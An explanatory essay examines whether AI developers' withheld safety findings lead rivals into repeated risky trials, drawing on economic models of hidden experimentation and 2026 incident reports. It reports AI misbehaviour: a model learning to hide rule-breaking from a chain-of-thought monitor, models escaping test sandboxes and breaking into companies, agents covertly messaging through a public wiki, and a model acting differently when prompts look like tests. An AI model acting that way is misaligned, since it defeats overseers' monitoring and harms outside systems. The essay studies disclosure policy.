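# Whether AI developers' withheld safety findings lead rivals into repeated risky trials

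## What counts as a withheld safety finding and a repeated trial

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, learn about the hazards of those systems largely by running the systems. They publish some of what they learn and withhold the rest. The question is whether this withholding causes competitors to run into the same hazards.

In a hypothetical case, company A lets an AI model work unattended on its computers. A second program, the monitor, reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and alerts an engineer when that reasoning mentions breaking a rule. As an extra precaution, A penalises such reasoning during training. After some weeks, the engineers notice that the model still breaks rules but no longer writes about it, so the monitor catches nothing. They drop the penalty, repair the system and tell nobody outside the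 company. Company B uses the same penalty and monitor. Six months later, a model at B wrecks a customer's records without triggering an alert.

A's silence may have caused B's accident, but B could have learned of the problem elsewhere. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, cite experimental work in which penalising visible reasoning made the reasoning harder to monitor, so a careful reader at B did not need A to disclose the problem. B could also have known about it and gone ahead anyway. If A's engineers had never noticed the change, A would have had no finding to disclose.

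The developers include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and companies outside it such as xAI and China's Moonshot AI. Third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test a developer's models, also learn of hazards. The best known are the nonprofit METR and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Evaluators sometimes find problems the developer has missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But evaluators depend on the developer for access. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, interviewed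 for *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), described the access of groups like METR as entirely at OpenAI's discretion. Public authorities, chiefly the European Commission's AI Office and some American states, receive the reports that their laws require.

### Three kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is something a developer has learned about a hazard. It may concern an incident, a failed safety technique or a bad test result.

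Lemieux and Abouzeid define a single incident as a documented departure from a specified norm by one agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) or by a coordinated set of agents. They also record whose norm it was, because the user, the developer and the owner of an affected computer may disagree about what the agent was allowed to do. If an agent that is short of disk space deletes another team's backups, that is an incident. If an engineer happens to cancel the command in time, it is a near miss, but the company learns the same thing from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that near misses will not always reach the threshold for a formal report, although they can matter for safety.

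A failed safety technique is a safeguard or training method that turns out not to work. For example, a company might remove hacking manuals from its training data so that its model won't learn to break into computers, then discover that the model learns the skill from ordinary programming texts. Nobody has been harmed and there is no event to log, but the company has learned that an approach a competitor may be about to try gives less protection than it seemed to.

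A bad test result is a measurement that points to danger before any incident. In a hypothetical example, a developer finds that a model follows its instructions when the prompt looks like a test but ignores some of them when the prompt looks like real work.

One episode can produce all three kinds of finding, but they reach outsiders by different routes. Developers already publish many test results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in adversarial experiments where it could not solve the task without escaping. Developers report incidents much less regularly. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*,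 that it was past time to set standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". (Misalignment is behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.) Developers seem to have no regular outlet for reporting failed techniques, which, unlike incidents, leave no victim who might go to the press.

The number of incidents can also far exceed the number of findings, since a thousand runs that expose the same weakness yield only one finding. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, many of them still unpublished. Some came from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave, and developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misconduct produces many incidents. Much appears to remain unpublished,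 but a rival might be able to use only a small part of it.

### What counts as a trial

A trial is any training run, test, internal use or public release whose outcome shows whether a hazard is real. A repeated trial is one in which a developer encounters a hazard that another developer had already encountered. Repetition alone does not show that the first developer withheld anything, since the second may have read a full account of what happened.

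Public release is an obvious kind of trial, but current models also act much earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The tasks often involve running code, so developers have the model work inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and restrict their effect on the outside world.

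If the sandbox fails to contain the model, the training run or test is itself the dangerous event. The main model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Testing can be riskier than release in one respect, because developers test what a model can do without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, as OpenAI did in that case.

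Internal use can also be a full trial, even though a company's own staff may look like a safe audience. Charnock and colleagues focus on models that perform what they call privileged tasks: AI research, writing training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A misaligned or compromised model in that position could distort safety research, slip exploitable flaws into code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. Internal use also reveals hazards that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial of a model built for long-running tasks, before any customer had it. The company gave some staff access, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and paused access. It then used those failures to build new evaluations.

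*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models a similar situation, in which two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality. Each player sees what the other chose but not the result, which is therefore a private outcome. A public release fits this model fairly well because competitors see the launch but may never hear what went wrong. A training run fits less well because competitors often do not know that it happened.

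### The four states of a finding

At any moment, a hazard is undetected, known only inside the company, disclosed to a few outsiders, or public.

Break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing are a clear example of an undetected hazard. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), the first happened in April, but neither Anthropic nor the affected companies knew of any until Anthropic searched its records in July, after OpenAI had announced its own incident. If another developer had met the same problem in June, Anthropic's silence would have looked like secrecy, but Anthropic had no finding to withhold. A law requiring disclosure would have made no difference in June, though better monitoring might have.

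It is not always clear whether a problem was undetected or known. A company may choose not to look. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* separates a firm's influence over which research gets done from its control over who sees the results. A developer that skips a test because it fears the answer has no finding to withhold. It may deserve blame, but the remedy is a duty to test. A team may also know something that the company's leaders do not. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Whether "OpenAI knew" in June depends on whether "OpenAI" means a team or the people with power to act. The second meaning is more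 useful here, because a team that has not alerted its own management is hardly in a position to warn a rival.

The plainest case of a withheld finding is one known only inside the company. OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board for about two months in 2026. According to Nolan, employees told Reuters they had known about this for weeks before Reuters published the story. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described publicly. If so, OpenAI withheld a further example of a known hazard, and rivals missed less information than the headlines implied. Outsiders cannot easily assess that defence because OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

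The same episode shows that a developer can report a finding to an outside body without sharing it with any competitor. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not give the date. Such a notice is incident reporting, which goes to a public authority, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a voluntary exchange among developers, or between them and governments and researchers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share some findings in March 2025, and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes talks on a narrower arrangement between two of them. A finding shared only within such a group is still withheld from developers outside it.

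A finding can also be partly public. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish summaries of their internal deployments and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. A rival who reads "we found a weakness in our monitoring and fixed it" learns that there was a problem but not what it was, which may or may not be enough to act on.

When a developer discloses a finding late, only a rival's trial that falls between discovery and disclosure can count as a result of the delay. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour and a procedure for disclosing future cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one of the six concerned a test in October 2025, about eleven months earlier, and another concerned agents that put files on the public internet in April. It adds that Anthropic, Meta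 and Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after the fact. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed limit, and they could well be the ones competitors most need to hear about.

### Five conditions for blaming secrecy

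For a withheld finding to have led a rival into a harmful repeated trial, five things must be true:

1. The first developer knows of the hazard.
2. The rival does not learn of it in some other way.
3. The hazard is common to both developers' systems.
4. The rival would have acted differently if told.
5. The repeated trial does real harm, or carries a serious risk of it.

A case supports the claim only so far as it meets all five, and this is more demanding than it looks. If each condition held in four cases out of five, given the ones before it, all of them together would hold in about one case in three. (The numbers are only an illustration; nobody has measured the real ones.)

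It is hard for outsiders to establish what a developer knew until the finding has come out. Lemieux and Abouzeid caution that the record they work from depends on what was disclosed. Anyone studying secrecy faces the same limit, because they can see findings that were disclosed late but not those that were never disclosed. A shortage of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

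A rival can also learn from its own tests, published research, third-party evaluators and the victims of an incident. Hugging Face announced the July break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part. A rival could have learned from that announcement that an attack had occurred, but not that models another developer was testing were responsible.

Whether two developers face a common hazard often depends on how broadly one describes it. OpenAI's models left their sandbox by exploiting a software flaw the company had not known about, while Anthropic's reached the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. The hazard is the same at both companies if one describes it as "a model under test attacks a real company", but not if one describes it by its immediate cause. A warning about OpenAI's software flaw would not have corrected Anthropic's misconfigured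 test.

A written commitment and one company's behaviour offer limited evidence on whether a rival would heed a warning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external research and insights from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments. Such warnings therefore have a place in the process, but it is unclear how much weight they get against a launch date. Anthropic's search of its records is better evidence because a competitor's disclosure prompted it, but the search covered trials Anthropic had already run. The condition requires a warning to change a trial that has not yet happened.

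The harm condition excludes many cases. Mills's sources said that most of the incidents under investigation were not known to have caused real-world harm. If a second developer rediscovers a weakness inside a sandbox that contains the model, it has wasted some money and perhaps usefully confirmed the first result. The repetition becomes serious when the sandbox fails, or when the model is already working on systems that other people depend on.

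## The case that secrecy makes rivals repeat dangerous trials

The best argument that secrecy causes repeated trials starts from economic theory, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, in which half of all AI developers publish their safety findings and the other half withhold them. Economists have modeled competitors who can see what their rivals are trying but not how it went. In these models, hiding failures never makes competitors give up on a hopeless option sooner, and often makes them give up later.

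These economists assume three of the five conditions for blaming secrecy: a player knows its own result, its rival has no other way to learn it, and the option is equally good or bad for both. They derive the fourth, that the rival would have acted differently if it had known the result. Their models leave out the fifth, serious harm to others, and adding it changes what the models imply about secrecy.

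### Two players and one risky option

Renault and colleagues study a turn-taking game in which players see each other's choices but not the results. The safe option costs nothing and pays nothing. The risky option costs c and is either good or bad. Its type is the same for both players and stays fixed throughout the game. A good option pays m with probability λ each time a player uses it, and a bad one never pays. One payment therefore proves that the option is good, but a run of failures may be due to a bad option or to bad luck.

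A player who knows that the option is good earns an average of g = λm − c per use, which the economists assume is positive. Earnings in the next round, after both players have had a turn, count for δ times as much as earnings now, where δ is below 1.

Suppose a player thinks the option is good with probability p. After a failed trial, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to p(1−λ) / [p(1−λ) + 1 − p]. Eventually another trial stops being worth its cost. A player on its own can weigh one last trial as follows. The trial costs c and pays pλm on average, and with probability pλ it reveals an option worth g in every later round. The player is indifferent when (1−δ)(pλm − c) + δpλg = 0. Solving for p gives the cutoff below which the player should give up:

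p* = c(1−δ) / [c(1−δ) + g(1−δ(1−λ))]

In a made-up example, the option is good with probability 0.5 at the start, and λ = 0.2, m = 10, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. Then g is 1 and the cutoff is 0.1/0.38, or about 0.263. Successive failures lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.444, 0.390, 0.339, 0.291 and 0.247. The player stops after the fifth failure, when the probability first falls below the cutoff.

When results are public, the two players share a single belief, and they also stop after five failures between them. Renault and colleagues show that this total is the same in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Players acting as a team would run more trials, because a success helps both of them and so justifies continuing at a lower chance of success. In the example, the team's cutoff is 0.176, and it would stop after seven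 failures.

The gap between five and seven comes from free-riding, in which a player waits for someone else to run an experiment and then uses the result. A player close to the cutoff may expect that if it holds back, its rival will run the next trial, and it will learn the same thing without running the trial itself.

If the results are hidden, there is a simple equilibrium in which each player runs five trials whatever the other does, so both give up only after ten failures in total. Neither player learns anything from watching the other during these trials, because both are following a fixed plan. Each player's next move after the five trials shows whether it had a success. If the players had pooled their results, they would have stopped after five failures in total.

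This equilibrium is a little artificial. Each player avoids quitting early because its rival threatens to respond by using the risky option forever, so that the quitter never finds out what the rival learned. A rival that has seen only failures would be foolish to carry out that threat, and Renault and colleagues exclude equilibria that depend on implausible beliefs of this sort when they derive their main bound. The example still shows the basic problem with secrecy, which is that two players can each hold half of the evidence without either knowing enough to stop.

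### Why a rival who carries on looks successful

In every Nash equilibrium with hidden results, not just that one, a bad option leads to at least as many failed trials as it would with public results. This is because a player who has had a success keeps using the risky option, so an observer who sees a rival carry on must give some weight to the possibility that the rival has succeeded. The observer is therefore more hopeful about the option than if it had seen every failure.

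A player can also exploit what its rival infers from its behaviour. With the same numbers but a starting probability of 0.30, a single public failure lowers the probability to about 0.255, which is below the cutoff, so both players stop. If results are hidden but both players still expect a player to stop after one failure, player 2 will take a second attempt by player 1 as evidence that the first succeeded, and will start using the risky option too. Player 1 can therefore try again after a failure to induce player 2 to run a trial, and can later tell from player 2's behaviour how that trial went.

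A player who bluffs runs one trial and learns the results of two. Renault and colleagues calculate the lowest belief at which bluffing is worthwhile, which is 0.196 in the example. Player 1's belief of 0.255 is well above that, so the players cannot settle on stopping after one failure.

The players cannot keep encouraging each other forever. If one of them persisted whatever happened, its persistence would carry no information, and the other would again have only its own failures to go by, so it would lose hope and stop. Renault and colleagues prove that failed trials always come to an end. They also prove limits on the number of failures for a narrower class of equilibria, in which the players do not randomise and do not draw implausible conclusions from unexpected moves. In these equilibria, the number lies roughly between the joint optimum and twice the joint optimum. The exact lower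 limit is two trials lower, so the example allows six to thirteen failures.

For some input values, no such equilibrium exists and the players have to randomise. The upper limit is unproven in those cases, but the general result that secrecy never reduces the number of failures still holds.

### How harm to outsiders changes the verdict

More failed trials are not necessarily bad. In the game, a failed trial hurts only the player who ran it, and the players experiment too little when results are public. Secrecy partly corrects this. The table compares outcomes in the worked example, first with no harm to outsiders and then with a harm of 0.4 each time either player uses the risky option. A payoff of 1 is what the pair would earn, before any harm, by using a good option from the first turn on, and a payoff of 0 is what they would earn by never trying.

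| | Failures before stopping | Joint payoff without harm | Joint payoff after subtracting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public results | 5 | 0.258 | 0.062 |
| Hidden results, simple equilibrium | 10 | 0.260 | −0.008 |
| Joint optimum | 7 without harm, 4 with harm | 0.273 | 0.067 |

When trials cause no harm, the players do very slightly better if their results are hidden. The extra trials are a drawback, but they make the players less likely to abandon a good option after bad luck. A good option fails five times in a row about 33% of the time and ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

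Adding harm reverses the ranking, even though the players behave as before because outsiders bear the damage. A team that took the damage into account would count 1.4 against each use instead of 1, which raises its cutoff to 0.332 and makes it stop after four failures. The outcome with public results is now close to the best possible, while the outcome with hidden results is slightly worse than if nobody had tried the option.

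In this example, public results are better than hidden ones if the harm per use is above only about 0.01, or 1% of what the player gives up to run a trial. The optimal stopping point depends more on the details. If the harm ended with the first success, perhaps because the success also showed how to use the option safely, the team would stop after six failures instead of four, though ten would still be too many.

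The argument against secrecy is much weaker for trials that don't endanger other people. The harm from free-riding also depends on the kind of trial. Outsiders may well welcome the delay when a developer waits for a competitor to be the first to release an agent that works unattended. But they lose if it waits for a competitor to pay for a careful test inside a secure sandbox, because a test that everyone needs may not happen. Renault and colleagues cite related work by Bonatti and Hörner on teams whose members see the results but not each other's effort. Those members work less and put things off. A rule that made all findings public could similarly reduce or delay the more expensive kinds of safety testing, unless it also required developers to do the tests.

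### Leaving a rival in a dead end

In this game, one player's success takes nothing from the other, so neither has a reason to want the other to fail. If they could talk freely, much of the problem might go away. Renault and colleagues discuss an almost identical game, by Heidhues, Rady and Strack, in which players can do so. A player who knows the option is good has no incentive to lie about it, and the pair can reach the best joint outcome if they start out optimistic enough.

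AI developers compete, so the model in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) fits them better. Two firms race along a risky line of research, which may lead to a large prize or turn out to be a dead end. They can also work on a safe line with a smaller but certain prize. The first firm to finish a line takes its prize. One firm is stronger, meaning it makes discoveries faster. A success becomes public, for instance through a patent, but a firm cannot see which line its rival is working on or whether the rival has hit a dead end.

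A firm that finds a line of research is a dead end moves to a safe one and says nothing, so it has the safe line to itself while its rival is stuck on the dead end. Akcigit and Liu's main example is drug research, where competing firms try similar compounds and drop them because they are toxic or don't work. A toxic compound is a good analogy for an AI hazard, since the second firm to test it repeats the danger as well as wasting money.

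Even a little competition gives a firm an incentive to stay silent. A firm gains nothing by hiding a dead end if the safe line of research is worth nothing, but hiding it is better than revealing it once the safe line is worth even a dollar more than it costs. Akcigit and Liu estimate that competition over a net return of one dollar would cause $19.3 million in losses, about 12% of the value that the firms could create by sharing what they know.

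They distinguish two sources of loss. The "dead-end inefficiency" is the time a firm spends on a line of research that its rival already knows is hopeless. The "early-switching inefficiency" occurs when a firm gives up on a line that may well be good because it has heard nothing from its rival and begins to suspect that the line is a dead end.

Bayes' rule shows how that suspicion grows. Suppose the rival makes discoveries at rate λ. If the line is good, the firm sees nothing from its rival only if the rival has discovered nothing by time t, which has probability e^(−λt). If the line is bad, the rival may also have found the dead end, switched quietly and not yet finished the safe line. That adds λt·e^(−λt) to the probability of seeing nothing. Starting from a probability μ₀ that the line is good, a firm that has discovered nothing itself and seen nothing from its rival now puts that probability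 at

μ₀ / [1 + (1−μ₀)λt]

In Akcigit and Liu's race, a firm becomes less hopeful when it sees nothing, whereas a player in the game with visible choices becomes more hopeful when it sees its rival carry on. In their drug-industry example, the weaker firm starts with a probability of about 17%, which falls to about 6% after 36 months without news, and the firm then switches to the safe line. The stronger firm stays on the risky line until something happens.

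Akcigit and Liu calibrate their model with reports from the American drug industry's trade association. In their simulations, firms spend an average of $499 million per successful risky drug when they hide dead ends and $382 million when they share them. Hiding dead ends also raises the two firms' combined research time on the risky line from 11 years to 14.9. Across the levels of competition they test, the total loss is 12–13% of the best achievable value, and nearly all of it comes from repeated dead ends. Akcigit and Liu warn that the small loss from early switching does not include the harm to consumers, who may wait almost four years longer for a drug.

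These percentages come from a simple model that uses industry figures. They don't measure how much research real drug companies have duplicated, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages in AI. The more useful finding is that firms competing on their next project have a reason to keep quiet about the failure of their last one, even when telling the rival would cost almost nothing.

### Paying for news of failure

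Akcigit and Liu also propose a scheme to encourage firms to disclose dead ends. A firm that finds one reports it to a mediator, and its rival pays for the information. The payment has to be large enough that the firm reports at once instead of using the delay to get ahead. It must also discourage the firm from leaving the scheme once it has made a discovery, and both firms must expect to do better inside the scheme than outside it.

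The necessary payments are modest. When the safe line offers a net return of $10 million, the weaker firm would receive $4.7 million for reporting a dead end and the stronger firm $1.8 million. Sharing would recover about $22 million. The weaker firm gets more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line.

Akcigit and Liu include a mediator because of a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge a piece of information without seeing it and, after seeing it, no longer needs to pay for it. Akcigit and Liu say they are not offering a practical scheme, since the right payments depend on details that a real mediator would not know. They also assume that a firm can use data to prove that it has reached a dead end.

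That assumption would be hard to meet for AI safety. A developer could show its logs, but a technique that failed on one model may work on another. Paying for incidents would also reward carelessness, because careless developers would have more incidents to report. This problem does not arise in the economic model, where nobody can create a dead end in order to sell it. Payment seems better suited to failed safety techniques, which take effort to investigate and which developers have little other reason to write up.

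Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki, in *Rewarding Failure*, make a similar case from a legal perspective. Intellectual property law rewards successful research, while people treat failed research as money lost, even though knowledge of the failure would help other firms avoid the same fruitless work. Akcigit and Liu mention an inducement other than payment. The Bermuda Principles of 1996, an international agreement, required biologists to put their human genome data online, and funders gave no grant money to scientists who refused. It is less obvious who could put similar pressure on an AI developer that raises its money from investors.

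### What carries over to AI developers

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI systems. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that without a shared record of failures, "companies repeatedly make the same mistakes" and "every product team starts from zero". He compares AI with aviation, which became safe by studying and archiving its accidents. He also thinks fear of lawsuits keeps companies from recording their failures.

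McGregor's opinion deserves some weight because he has catalogued incidents for eight years, but his post doesn't count repeated mistakes. The incidents he describes range from a misread T-shirt to deepfake fraud, and he calls them profoundly different events with different causes. His complaint also covers publicly reported mistakes, which a team can repeat because nobody filed the story where an engineer would find it. If their assumptions fit, the economic models help with the narrower question of what happens when a rival has no way of knowing about an earlier mistake.

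Public releases fit Renault and colleagues' game better than other trials do, but still imperfectly. A developer might sell an agent that can work unattended on customers' computers. Its competitors can see that the product is still on the market after six months, but not the near misses or the safeguards that failed and had to be replaced. If they conclude from the product's survival that unattended agents are safe enough, they may go ahead with less caution than the first developer's engineers would advise.

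Competitors who took a continued release as a sign of safety would be making an error that the players in the game never make. In the game, a player who has learned that the option is good has a reason to continue, and the option is good for its rival too. A developer may continue because customers are paying, whether or not the product is dangerous. A continued release is therefore decent evidence that a product makes money but rather poor evidence that it is safe. Competitors who understand this will not be misled, but they still will not learn about the hazard.

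Training runs and internal tests are more like the hidden research in Akcigit and Liu's race, and a failed safety technique fits that model best. If one developer quietly gives up on filtering hacking manuals out of its training data, a competitor may spend months on the same filter. The competitor may also miss the filter's failure and release a model that relies on it for protection, a danger that the drug example does not have.

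The early-switching effect applies here too. If developers usually announce safety techniques that work, researchers elsewhere may take a long silence about one technique as a sign that it doesn't work, and drop it. This spares them some dead ends, but it could also lead them to abandon a good method that a competitor hasn't finished testing.

The argument that secrecy makes rivals repeat dangerous trials applies less well to bad test results. A test normally gives a graded measurement, such as a rate of misbehaviour. Once a competitor knows what to look for, it can often run a similar test on its own model, so the test itself may be the most useful thing to share.

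Incidents are the hardest to fit into either model because they reverse how evidence works in the Renault game. In that game, a single success proves that the option is good, while a failure only lowers confidence in it. In safety work, a single serious incident can prove that a hazard is real, but no number of uneventful trials proves that it isn't. The theorems of Renault and colleagues do not cover this case, but the underlying argument can still hold, as another invented example shows.

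Suppose there is a 50% chance that a way of running agents is hazardous, and that each trial of a hazardous method has a 20% chance of causing an incident. Developer A runs five trials, has an incident and says nothing. Developer B runs five trials without an incident. From its own trials alone, B should estimate a 25% chance, approximately, that the method is hazardous. If B also believes that A would have announced any incident, it will count A's silence as five more clean trials and lower its estimate to about 10%. If B thinks A announces incidents half the time, its estimate will be about 18%. But the method is hazardous, so B's next five trials have a 67% chance of causing at least one incident.

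Withholding an incident therefore misleads competitors most when the developer is known for openness. When a developer never discloses anything, competitors learn nothing from its silence and have to rely on their own trials. This leaves them worse off than a warning would, but it does not give them false confidence.

*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models a race between two firms that look for information before deciding whether to take a risky step, such as starting mass production of a self-driving car. The first to take the step has an advantage. Conclusive bad news arrives faster than conclusive good news, so a firm that finds nothing becomes more confident. Neither firm can see what the other has found or done, so a firm may keep working on a project that its rival has given up as hopeless, and may eventually launch a doomed product. Fear that the rival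 will move first also tends to make firms investigate less.

Hidden bad news can make competitors more cautious. Bai describes a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which firms can see a rival launch but may not see it quit. When a firm is ready to launch and nobody else has, its rivals may have found a problem and quit, so it gathers more information before going ahead.

Which of these reactions is more likely in AI probably depends on whether competitors would notice that a product hasn't launched. If every large developer could sell a certain kind of agent and none did, a newcomer would have good reason to hesitate. But a developer that finds a hazard will often patch the system and release it anyway, so competitors have no missing launch to notice. Competitors also rarely see internal use, so they are unlikely to notice its absence either. In those cases, suspicion seems unlikely to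 make up for a missing warning.

Finally, both of the main models have two players, but AI has many more developers, which could make repetition considerably worse. If six developers each ran five trials in the worked example before giving up, they would accumulate thirty failures. With public results, they would still stop after five in total. For a team of six, the same method gives an optimum of twelve failures, or eight if harm to outsiders is counted. Renault and colleagues do not prove a result for six players, but they note that the factor of two in their upper limit reflects the number of players. However, more developers also create more chances for a finding to leak, and a developer that sees several competitors drop the same product may guess the reason.

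Multiplying the failures in this way also assumes that all the developers face the same hazard, which does happen. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, a problem in tests run by one outside firm, Irregular, led to break-ins by models from all four developers. Irregular informed the developers in late July 2026. A timely warning from any one of them might have protected the others, but only if that developer had first noticed its own break-in.

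## The case that rivals repeat hazards for other reasons

A developer can repeat a rival's mistake even if the rival has hidden nothing. The developer may have heard about the hazard and decided, rightly or wrongly, that its own system was different, or it may have accepted the risk to keep up with a competitor. If most repeated trials happen for reasons like these, ending secrecy would prevent few of them.

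### How findings leak

Industrial secrets tend not to last long. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published one of the first systematic studies of how fast technical information reaches competitors, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they usually knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

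AI findings can leak through published papers, staff who change employers and suppliers that work for several developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, moved to Anthropic in 2024. An engineer who has spent six months on a filter that didn't work is unlikely to propose the same filter to a new employer, even if a confidentiality agreement stops them from explaining why. Developers can therefore learn from a rival's failures by hiring its staff, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A supplier such as Irregular, the testing firm involved in the 2026 break-ins, can see the same fault at several clients, though its contracts may stop it from telling one client about another.

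Even if every finding leaked at the speed Mansfield measured, the warnings could arrive too late in AI, where large developers release new models every few months. Suppose a rival runs one trial of a hazardous method every three months, and each trial has a 20% chance of causing an incident. If the warning takes a year to arrive, the rival will have run four trials, with a 59% chance of at least one incident. If it takes 18 months, the rival will have run six trials, and the chance rises to 74%.

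Published research can take even longer to influence other firms. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the delay by when companies cite each other's work. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Those figures probably overstate how long firms take to learn from each other, because a researcher may read a paper long before citing it, and AI researchers often post papers online as soon as they finish them.

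Failures may also leak more slowly than successes. A competitor can buy a new product and take it apart, but an abandoned technique leaves nothing to buy. Neither of Mansfield's averages measures how fast news of failures spreads. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that organisations learning from others see too few failures, because failed organisations have disappeared and the business press prefers to write about successful ones. That argument concerns whole companies, but outsiders probably also see too few of the failed projects inside companies that survive.

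Some failures don't even reach the company's own managers. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Edmondson concludes that many failures go unreported. When a failure goes unreported, only the few people who did the work can take the finding out of the company.

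The argument from leaks is therefore strongest for incidents with outside victims and weakest for failed safety techniques.

### How much one failure reveals about another system

A rival that hears of a failure still has to decide whether the failure applies to its own system. Suppose developers A and B are each trying the same kind of safety technique, and each gives it a 0.5 probability of working on its own model. With probability q, the two models are alike, so the technique must work on both or on neither. Otherwise, the two outcomes are independent.

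A then proves that the technique doesn't work on its model and tells B. If the models share the same state, the technique can't work for B either. If they don't, B's probability is still 0.5. B's new estimate is therefore

q × 0 + (1−q) × 0.5 = 0.5(1−q)

In the previous section's worked example, a developer on its own gave up when its estimate fell below 0.263. A's report lowers B's estimate below that cutoff only if q is more than about 0.47. If q is lower, meaning the models are less closely related, B will sensibly run its own trial despite the warning.

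The threshold depends on B's initial confidence. If B had started at 0.8, q would have to exceed about 0.67 to stop B. The threshold also depends on who is liable for the damage. If B were liable for the harm of 0.4 per use that outsiders suffered in that example, its cutoff would rise to about 0.455, and any q above about 0.09 would stop it.

The type of failure matters even more. A may have only a run of five disappointing trials rather than proof, and in the worked example that run could still be bad luck. B would stop at once on hearing of these failures only if q were above about 0.94.

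But a warning can be useful without stopping B at once. The table shows how many failed trials B would run before giving up, after A reports proof that the technique fails on A's model.

| q | B's estimate after the report | B's failed trials before it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

When q is 0.3, the report removes three failed trials out of five, though it doesn't prevent repetition. A rival's failure rarely decides whether a developer starts a trial, but people who make this argument tend to overlook how soon the trial ends.

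Nobody knows the value of q for AI hazards, but drug research offers a rough comparison. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) cites a review of 142 drug projects at AstraZeneca. About half of the safety failures in clinical trials were related to the drug's target (the part of the body's chemistry it was meant to act on), so a competitor's drug with the same target might well have had the same problem. The other half were side effects elsewhere in the body, which a different compound might avoid. This suggests a q of about 0.5 for drugs that share a target, which is close to the threshold.

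Shared methods should raise q. If one developer finds that penalising visible reasoning makes its model harder to monitor, others that train their models the same way have good reason to expect the same. Shared evaluators and suppliers can also raise q, but a flaw in one company's own sandbox software may not affect anyone else.

B can also learn more about q if A explains what went wrong. Suppose q is 0.3 and A says only that the technique failed. B then runs up to two more trials, whether or not its model shares the problem. If A describes the cause well enough for B to check, B will find the same problem in 30% of cases and can stop immediately, and it can safely ignore the warning in the other 70%. A low q is therefore a reason to make reports more detailed, as well as a reason to think that silence does little harm.

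### Running a trial despite a known hazard

A developer may also understand a warning, accept that it applies and go ahead anyway. This can be profitable if it would lose customers by delaying and other people would suffer most of the damage.

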